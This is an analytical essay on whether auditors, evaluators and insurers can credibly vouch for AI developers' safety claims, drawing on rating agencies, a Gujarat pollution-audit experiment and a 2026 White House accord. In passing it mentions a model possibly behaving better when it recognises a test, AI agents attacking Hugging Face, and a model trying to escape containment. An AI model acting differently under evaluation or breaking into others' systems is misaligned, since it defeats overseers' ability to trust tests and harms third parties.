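Moody's says that its mistake was honest. Weill (2010), who led its monitoring of mortgage securities in 2007, told the Commission in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that early that year the company believed the securities it rated had enough protection. The guarantors' losses support this account, because they show that well-paid people with every reason to be careful made the same error. Griffin and Tang's study casts doubt on it for some ratings. Honest error and shading probably both played a part, and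 they call for different remedies. Paying agencies differently would have reduced the shading of ratings, but would not have corrected a belief that almost everyone in the market held.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Bond ratings are a poor test of how payment affects honesty, because the agencies faced a difficult forecasting problem as well as a conflict of interest. Pollution audits are simpler. An auditor samples waste water or chimney gas and compares the reading with a legal limit, and someone else can take another sample the next week to check it.

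In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and send its readings to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports.

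Many audit firms charged so little that they seemed not to be doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then about $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. An audit firm could afford to charge these prices if it skipped some of the sampling and made up the results.

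With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. They randomly chose about half the plants, 233, for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small profit.
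- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks on a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the reports from both groups of auditors with independent readings.

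### What changed when plants could not choose

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. A false reading in that range let a plant pass without looking implausibly clean.

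The table combines the results for all the pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the study's figures, assuming that auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit.

| | Plant hires its auditor | Assigned auditor, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84% | 67% |
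| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| False pass rate (share of readings over the limit that auditors passed) | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading the auditor passed was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

Under the usual system, the regulator learned very little from a pass. Someone who knew only that 56% of readings were within the limit should have been 66% sure that a given reading was within it after seeing a pass. The new system cut false passes by about 80%.

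In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it was assigned than at the plants that had hired it. The difference between the two systems was therefore not simply a result of the researchers finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few plants in the comparison group had extreme readings that increased the measured effect. With those readings capped, the reduction is between 0.11 and 0.14.

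Honest reports led only the worst polluters to change, because the others were unlikely to be severely penalized. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than one and a half times over.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the new system together, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They have some evidence on pay for accuracy, because the bonuses began a year after the rest. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants with assigned auditors, and it jumped when the bonuses started. But they did not randomise the timing, so something else that year could have caused the jump. They doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and go on inventing results.

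The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results are good evidence that formal qualifications do not keep auditors honest when clients can replace them. Gujarat's auditors were certified, had term limits and could lose their licences, but about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed passed. Brundage and colleagues note that even the best current assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. Adding those features would help, but Gujarat's audits were unreliable despite having several of them.

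Back-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy for AI. They worked because the colleges could measure the same chimney again and get close to the true answer. An evaluator can do something similar for many capability claims, as Epoch AI did when it tested the released o3. But another team can't check a risk claim, such as METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, by repeating a measurement. Investors eventually found out which mortgage securities had failed, whereas a year without an AI catastrophe is little evidence of how likely one was.

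A second team could still repeat the parts of a risk review that involve measurement, such as test scores, samples of the model's reasoning and attacks on the monitoring. This would be expensive. The Gujarat reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including the plants' new pollution equipment, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most basic audit of an AI company would cost $300,000 or more.

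Back-checking only a sample is less reliable when an auditor has issued few verdicts. If one plant in five gets a back-check, an audit team with 15 plants has only about a 4% chance of going a year without one. At the same rate, an evaluator that has given four verdicts, as METR has on Anthropic, would have a 41% chance that none had been checked. It would make more sense to check all four.

Repeating a measurement also detects false reports better than it detects flawed methods. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so if the standard method had missed a pollutant, both would have missed it. The rating agencies made this kind of mistake, and an AI evaluator who repeats a developer's test could make it too. Two honest evaluators who both assume that a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions will agree whether or not the assumption is true. To guard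 against this, the second evaluator would have to use a different method and, ideally, look for reasons to reject the first one's conclusion.

Random assignment has more promise, but few organisations can examine a leading AI company's private evidence, and they need weeks to learn how the company works. The Gujarat experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign an auditor for longer than a year where the auditor has to learn the client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI better than annual changes.

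Some people have proposed a common fund for AI evaluators, which would resemble Gujarat's central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that a pool would leave clients free to shop for favourable auditors unless auditors were assigned to them. AI developers could likewise shop for evaluators, since they control access to their models as well as money. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

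Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day, whereas the colleges arrived without notice. An evaluator who tests a model on an agreed date has the same problem as the auditors, and may have another if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as METR feared Opus 4.6 might. Evaluators working inside a company could reduce the first problem by choosing which records to examine and when.

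### Whether reputation keeps vouchers honest

The usual reply is that auditors have reputations to protect. A rating is worth paying for only if investors believe it, so an agency that sells false ones will ruin its business. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in a market with a few large firms, each with more to lose.

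The rating agencies were a few large firms with a lot to lose, so their record is a fair test. The energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom kept high ratings until a few days before they went bankrupt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. Those failures, in 2001 and 2002, were highly public, but the agencies' revenues still doubled between 2002 and 2007. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which reported the revenue growth, accused the agencies of letting Wall Street influence their analysis and damage their reputations "for the money".

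Banker & Tradesman reports that a Senate investigation published in 2011 found internal documents in which staff at Moody's and Standard & Poor's warned about the worsening mortgage market. The agencies failed to act on these warnings, and had no financial incentive to rate more strictly.

Reputation failed to keep the rating agencies reliable, for reasons that might not apply everywhere. American rules tied the capital a bank had to hold to the ratings of its securities, and barred savings institutions from owning bonds below a certain grade, so many buyers needed ratings even if they distrusted the agencies. The errors in the mortgage ratings took years to appear and then appeared at all the main agencies at once, which left investors no obviously better agency to switch to. Only the issuers paid the agencies, and they also chose which agency to use. They had little use for strictness,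 so an agency could be known among them as easy to work with while investors still considered it reliable.

The rating agencies stayed in business and kept their position after a very large public failure. Paul Kanjorski, a former congressman who helped write the section on ratings in the 2010 reform law, told the Center for Public Integrity (2014) that "the change has been minuscule." A Bloomberg News column argues that the reforms did not address the root problems. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* reports that the same agencies now rate the debt behind the AI boom and have given some data-centre deals a triple-A. That doesn't show that the new ratings are wrong.

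Whether a penalty deters an auditor depends on its size and on the chance of being caught. If passing a false claim would bring in $1 million and discovery would cost $10 million, the penalty deters the auditor only if they think discovery is more than 10% likely. Discovery is usually more likely than that for a claim about what a released model can do, but the chance may be close to zero for a claim that an unreleased model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

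Evaluators such as METR have less to gain from a false endorsement than the rating agencies did, because they take no fees for risk assessments. It would also embarrass them more, since their standing depends mainly on researchers and members of the public who want them to be critical. Laws that require developers to hire an outside auditor could weaken these incentives, as the bank rules did for ratings. Developers would then need an auditor's signature whether or not anyone believed it, and could hire the auditor most willing to sign.

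## Insurance as a guarantee of AI developers' claims

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that governments should require the leading AI developers to carry liability insurance, which pays people a company is legally responsible for harming. He prefers this to letting developers choose their own auditors, because an insurer has to pay when it misjudges a risk.

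### Why an insurer might judge better than an auditor

Weil expects developers who can choose among licensed verifiers to shop for leniency, as bond issuers did. Officials could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but to recognise laxity they would need the expertise they had hoped the verifiers would provide. Under mandatory insurance, officials would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. The insurer would judge the danger itself or hire evaluators who answered to it. It would lose money on claims by charging too little, or lose the customer by charging too much.

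The insurer would also stay exposed to losses throughout the policy. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover a developer's whole business, with a fresh assessment whenever the developer starts an unusually large training run or lets the public download a model. He expects insurers to charge more when they can't tell how dangerous a model is, so developers would have a financial reason to give evaluators access.

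Weil's examples come from older technologies. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down, and they needed honest tests. Manufacturers now pay for the testing. Weil thinks this still works because the person who buys a kettle is usually the person it would injure, so buyers want a reliable safety mark. AI models differ because they can harm people who never bought them.

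He therefore considers car insurance a closer model. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against harming others. The insurers that pay the resulting claims fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Both examples show that insurers will pay for serious testing when they bear the losses, but not that bearing losses is enough. The main counter-example is cyber insurance, which covers data breaches and similar attacks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced shallow security requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms.

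Trout (2026), who works for an AI insurance start-up, replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring basic protections. Trout also describes a worse practice, in which some insurers responded to a breach by supplying lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A liability insurer pays when its customer is legally responsible, so it can sometimes save money by making harm harder to prove. Trout wants the law to require disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

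An insurer can also profit from covering a developer whose claims it doesn't believe. Suppose two developers each buy $50 million of cover, and each says that a loss of that size is extremely unlikely. If the insurer puts the yearly chance at 0.1% for one and 5% for the other, it needs about $50,000 a year from the first and $2.5 million from the second to cover expected payments. Both developers can truthfully tell their customers that they are insured, but the customers may never see the premiums, which reflect the insurer's estimates of the risk.

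### What insurers sell

A few firms sell insurance specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018, and its aiSure product comes closest to guaranteeing a capability claim. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026), the customer first promises its own buyers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs that promise. If a company claims that its software catches 95% of fraudulent payments but it catches only 85%, the policy pays without anyone having to prove negligence.

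Most of the newer cover comes from start-ups backed by Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates take on risks.

| Seller | What triggers payment | How the seller judges the risk | Most it pays per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model misses an agreed performance target | Measured performance against the target | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false answers or breaches of regulation | Experience from over 500 evaluations of AI systems | $25 million |
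| AIUC | An AI agent fails, for example by inventing facts or leaking data | Certification against AIUC's own standard | $50 million |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires safeguards such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources, and a company must reach set scores in outside tests repeated every quarter. The voice company ElevenLabs was AIUC's first publicly named policyholder.

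When AIUC launched, its co-founder Rune Kvist compared its standard to SOC 2 (Fortune, 2025). The allegations against Delve have since made that comparison less favorable. But AIUC's customers can buy insurance along with the certificate, whereas an accountant who signs a SOC 2 report doesn't promise to pay if a breach follows.

AIUC-1 is for companies that build or use AI agents, and it has no requirements for the developers of the underlying models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit clear in a comparison of AI standards. The report comes mainly from AIUC, and its co-authors include Weil and people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. A certificate for ElevenLabs may be good evidence about its voice agents, but it provides no evidence about whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are as safe as those companies claim.

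Insurers also seem to base their cover more on what they can measure than on what goes wrong. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies and exclusions, using mostly public marketing material. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but a companion study of 3,054 public incidents found no case of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift rarely makes the news, so the incident records probably understate it, but the mismatch is still large.

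### What insurers exclude

Most insurance that might pay for an AI failure was not written with AI in mind. A general business policy that doesn't mention AI may cover a loss that an AI system causes, which insurers call "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies, which AIUC does sell. However, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not price AI risks. Silent cover may pay a victim, but it doesn't support developers' claims about their AI, because no one assessed the AI before promising to pay.

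Insurers are now excluding AI risks from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional clauses that took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest clause excludes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The other two exclude only some of these. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups, including AIG, Great American, W. R. Berkley, Chubb and Travelers, have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests. Some insurers may only want the option to exclude AI. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

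W. R. Berkley's proposed wording is especially broad. It would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because someone accused it of using AI.

The insurers' reasons are mostly about uncertainty. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) cites the insurer Mosaic, which said AI is too much of a "black box" to establish who is liable. AIG told regulators that claims would probably increase. Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, reports that American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, from a very low starting point. The size of claims is just as hard to predict. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

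An individual evaluator's refusal to endorse a claim can be very informative. An insurer's decision to exclude every customer's AI losses is much less so, because the insurer hasn't compared careful developers with reckless ones. The decision shows that the insurer cannot price the risk on terms it likes, but it is little evidence about any particular model.

From 2019, Lloyd's required policies to state whether they covered cyber losses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). A similar rule for AI would tell policyholders whether they are covered and force insurers to decide which AI risks to back. Insurers are currently excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it, according to Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist whose company sells risk evidence to insurers. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know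 They've Lost Cover*, reports Kenneally's view that many companies have lost cover without realising it.

### What the leading developers can buy

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can buy ordinary business insurance and limited cover for AI risks. CSIS cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That amount would have covered a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, which Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds.

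George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that AI developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Nick Studer of the broker Marsh says that insurance capacity is too low for every kind of risk the AI boom creates, though this is changing. Both men's firms earn money from selling insurance, so they have a financial incentive to meet the demand if they can.

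Both developers have reportedly also explored using a "captive" insurer, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it adds almost nothing as a voucher because the developer is still backing its own opinion with its own money. If the captive passes some of the risk to an outside reinsurer, that reinsurer's willingness to accept it would be better evidence.

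Developers don't offer much of a guarantee themselves. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are similar. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because the model gave a wrong answer, it can recover at most $200,000. The main exception is that both companies will cover customers against intellectual property claims. Their contracts therefore give customers a much larger financial guarantee against being sued for copying than against wrong answers.

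Existing policies may also fail to cover the incidents that worry people most. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers how insurance would apply to an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. The victim's cyber policy would probably cover the attack, because such policies usually cover break-ins regardless of who or what carries them out. The developer's cyber policy would not automatically pay for an attack on someone else. Its professional liability policy would generally require a wrongful act by the company, which may be hard to show if the agents acted on their own.

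Even a policy that covers far less than the possible loss can be useful evidence, because it shows that an outsider examined the system and accepted some of the risk. Hindustan Times notes that insurers often test AI systems in simulations before covering them. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the insurer examined the system and how much it could lose.

### What insurers can see

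CSIS considers lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. An insurer usually can't tell which models a customer uses, what the customer uses them for, or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for Lloyd's insurers, the 144 participants relied mostly on opinion because insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues also point out that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

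Models with restricted access are even harder for insurers to assess. After Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most advanced models and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk."

Weil answers that insurers can charge extra for what they don't know. This would work if a developer could lower its premium by opening its records. In a voluntary market, however, high prices may drive away careful developers and leave the insurer with reckless ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Mandatory cover would keep the careful developers from leaving, which is one of the better arguments for it, but it would not by itself show the insurer which developers were careful.

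Insurers may also have reasons not to inspect their customers' systems. Joerg Proeve, a former insurance executive, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that a cyber insurer can face a legal claim if it finds a hole in a customer's network and doesn't act on it. Customers are also reluctant to share information, because an insurer could use it to reject a later claim. For years, cyber insurers relied on questionnaires in which customers said they used multi-factor logins, but Proeve says half of those customers hadn't set them up properly. Insurers began checking only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

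That wave was costly for cyber insurers, but they survived it and learned from it. Weil's proposal would have to make insurers examine AI developers before one causes a serious loss. CSIS suggests that licensed verifiers could supply the missing evidence, and argues that an insurer using their reports would still risk its own money. Fathom, the non-profit that funded the study, developed the licensed-verifier idea and so has an interest in that conclusion. Still, insurance and licensed verification fit together well if the insurer, not the developer, chooses the verifier.

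### When the evaluator sells the insurance

Armilla and AIUC both evaluate the systems they help to insure. Proeve objects that their evaluations are therefore not independent. Weil would presumably reply that an evaluator that pays for its own mistakes has more reason to be strict than one that doesn't, but this argument depends on whether the evaluator does pay.

The firm that certifies an AI agent may lose little money if the agent fails. Leung and colleagues describe Armilla, AIUC and Testudo as managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies on behalf of insurers. Proeve reports that AIUC writes policies on behalf of Beazley, a large insurer at Lloyd's, so Beazley's money is at stake when a certified AI agent causes a loss. A managing general agent that earns a commission on each sale has a motive to certify more customers, much like an auditor. It also has a motive to be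 careful, since the insurer could stop working with it after heavy losses, and its contract may give it a share of the profit or loss. Customers would need to know those terms to judge how much to trust its certificate.

One advantage of AIUC's dependence on others is that Beazley's staff can question AIUC's methods before accepting AIUC's customers, which a buyer reading a certificate cannot do. But if Beazley simply accepts AIUC's scores, the certificate and the policy reflect a single opinion, as triple-A ratings and bond insurers' guarantees largely did before 2008.

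Proeve would prefer an independent body that turned technical tests into evidence for insurers, and he compares its position to that of a credit-rating agency between borrower and lender. The comparison is unfortunate given the agencies' poor record, and it raises the question of who would pay the new body. If insurers paid, it would resemble the crash-testing institute more than Moody's.

### Harms larger than the policy

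A policy limit caps what the insurer can lose, which also limits its incentive to assess the risk of larger losses. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and another has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion. With a $50 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year in either case and would charge both the same premium, even though the second developer's expected harm is a thousand times greater.

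Raising the limit helps only until the insurer runs out of money. Beyond that point the insurer is "judgment-proof", so a court could order it to pay but nobody could collect. Weil accepts this and says that for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He offers several further measures.

One option is to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Disclosure would let outsiders compare insurers' reasoning and look for gaps, which would be more useful than a certificate alone. Liability would help less, because if an insurer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and it happens, the estimate may still have been honest and even right, and the insurer may no longer exist.

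Another option is to share liability among developers, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does among American nuclear reactor operators. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. Under a similar scheme, every AI developer would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, and rivals know the technology better than most insurers do. But $13 billion is less than a thousandth of what COVID-19 cost the United States, which Weil puts at $16 trillion.

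Trout suggests that developers go further and form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear operators have one that helps enforce standards across the industry. Because no single member would control it, a mutual could be a much better check on a developer than a captive. But its members would still share many methods and assumptions, so they could all overlook the same danger.

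Weil's third measure is a public backstop like the one for terrorism, under which the American government shares insured losses up to $100 billion a year. This would make it easier for insurers to offer cover, but it could also make them less cautious. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and encourages risk-taking. They prefer the nuclear arrangement because the industry pays first.

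Government can also charge developers for insuring them. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which developers pay a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts' risk estimates. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers more common than respondents predicted. An expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. When setting a developer's fee, the government could ignore that developer's own answers, so that the developer gains nothing by understating its risk. The fees would reflect risks that private insurers ignore, but their accuracy would depend on the experts' estimates.

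Weil also wants courts to punish near misses, with damages large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. The 2024 paper objects that such damages may be unconstitutional, that courts would have to guess how close a small accident came to becoming a large one, and that developers might decide it is safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safeguards.

Finally, Weil argues that many precautions serve both purposes. Better containment would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and would also matter if a far more dangerous model tried to escape. This argument is persuasive for security and monitoring, but weaker for dangers that don't produce small claims first. An insurer concerned about false answers and data leaks has little financial reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

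The best evidence that insurers can judge rare disasters comes from nuclear power. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that means an incident every four years versus one every 200 years. The insurers, who employed engineers and inspected the plants, turned out to be roughly right. The bond insurers of 2008 also had a lot to lose but relied on faulty models, so having money at stake seems to help most when insurers do their own inspections.

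### One fault and a thousand claims

Insurance normally works because customers' losses don't all happen together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It should expect to pay $10 million a year on average. If the faults behind the claims are independent, the yearly total will nearly always fall between $4 million and $17 million, and it will exceed $20 million in fewer than two years in a thousand.

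Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a single fault in it that has a 1% chance of appearing in a given year. The expected loss is still $10 million a year. But on average, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the remaining year. If it collects $10 million a year in premiums, it would need a century to save that much.

The insurer would also have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. It would then look careful and very profitable, and customers might mistake its success for proof that the model was reliable.

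If the insurer charges enough to be safe, customers may not buy the policies. Suppose it keeps $1 billion in reserve and its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk. The reserve then costs $50 million a year, and each customer would have to pay about $60,000, compared with about $11,000 if the faults were independent and a $20 million reserve were enough. Leung and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst shared loss.

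The real market falls between the two cases. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply models for over 80% of business use. If the 1,000 customers were split evenly among three models with independent faults, the chance of a large loss in a given year would rise to about 3%, but each loss would be about $333 million. Many software companies also keep a second developer's model as a backup, which helps if the first model goes offline but much less if it keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

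Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". According to Regulation Tomorrow, Gallagher Re has also warned that reliance on a few model providers could produce losses across many policies at once.

However, Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that specialists think catastrophic losses directly linked to AI are unlikely soon, because many companies still use agents only in limited ways. William Altman of the risk-modelling firm CyberCube expects the danger to grow as businesses depend more on agents.

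For now, insurers protect themselves by keeping coverage limits low and excluding failures that originate with the model's developer. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers one model's failure across many customers. Capital markets could in theory take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. But nobody has agreed on a measurable event that would trigger payment, and a model going offline may have little to do with how much its customers lose.

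The exclusions weaken insurance as a guarantee of a developer's claims. If a policy excludes faults in the underlying model, the insurer loses nothing when the developer has overstated the model's reliability, so it has little reason to check. The customer may also be unable to find out whether the exclusion applies. An agent's costly mistake could come from the model or from the way the customer set it up, and without detailed technical records it is often impossible to tell which.

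## The White House accord and the laws on outside auditors

Insurers mostly decline to vouch for the leading developers' claims. Until 2026, American developers could choose whether to have an outside auditor examine those claims. Six companies have now promised the White House that they will hire one, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Several bills would have the government license the auditors.

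### What the companies promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

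- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, especially around cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company acts on them.

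Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review explains that it has no legal force. Nobody faces a penalty for breaking it, and no federal agency supervises it. The companies don't have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have only a company's statement that it passed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the next day that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in each lab's technology. No company had completed an audit under the accord at that point.

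An outside auditor may also check only whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose a company's rule is to review one in fifty of its AI agents' sessions for signs of trouble. If staff did so, an auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended, without considering whether one in fifty is enough. SOC 2 reports have the same limit, because the company being audited lists its own controls. The accord allows an auditor to ask whether the reviews catch real trouble, but doesn't require it. Confirming the controls would still not settle whether the risk of a catastrophe is low, which is the claim METR has been reviewing at Anthropic.

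The signatories set deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for setting up controls. The companies are due to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

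Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that December 31 is the deadline for hiring an auditor, and that no company has a deadline for finishing an audit. Each company will therefore hire its auditor up to a month before it has to settle the standards. An experienced auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, but would then be testing the company against rules the auditor had helped to write. Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the developers' own Frontier Model Forum.

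### The evaluators named so far

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the four firms' work supports its commitments under the accord. Anthropic had named METR, SecureBio and Accenture by mid-October, in an announcement that also mentioned the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have the same deadline of 31 December.

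Both OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators and negotiated separate terms with each. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluator's team. This could help a company protect the valuable secrets that team members will see, but the company could also use the power to keep out a researcher who has criticised it.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may well meet this standard, even though Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. The article also cites an open letter in which a group of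 evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a stricter standard that Accenture would fail.

The stricter test seems better because a consultancy that could survive without Anthropic might still soften a report to protect a profitable partnership, much as large rating agencies did to keep a few big issuers as clients. METR has no such partnership to protect, although it does need access.

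### What working auditors say is missing

Professional auditors have made some of the most specific criticisms of the accord. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and sells AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories did not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

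Desai describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped design the controls it tested, readers should question its objectivity. If it left out the biggest dangers, customers may mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Goodfire's work at OpenAI partly resembles this example, because Goodfire will help debug training runs and also publish some findings about them. It could do both honestly, but its published findings would be weak evidence that the debugging worked.

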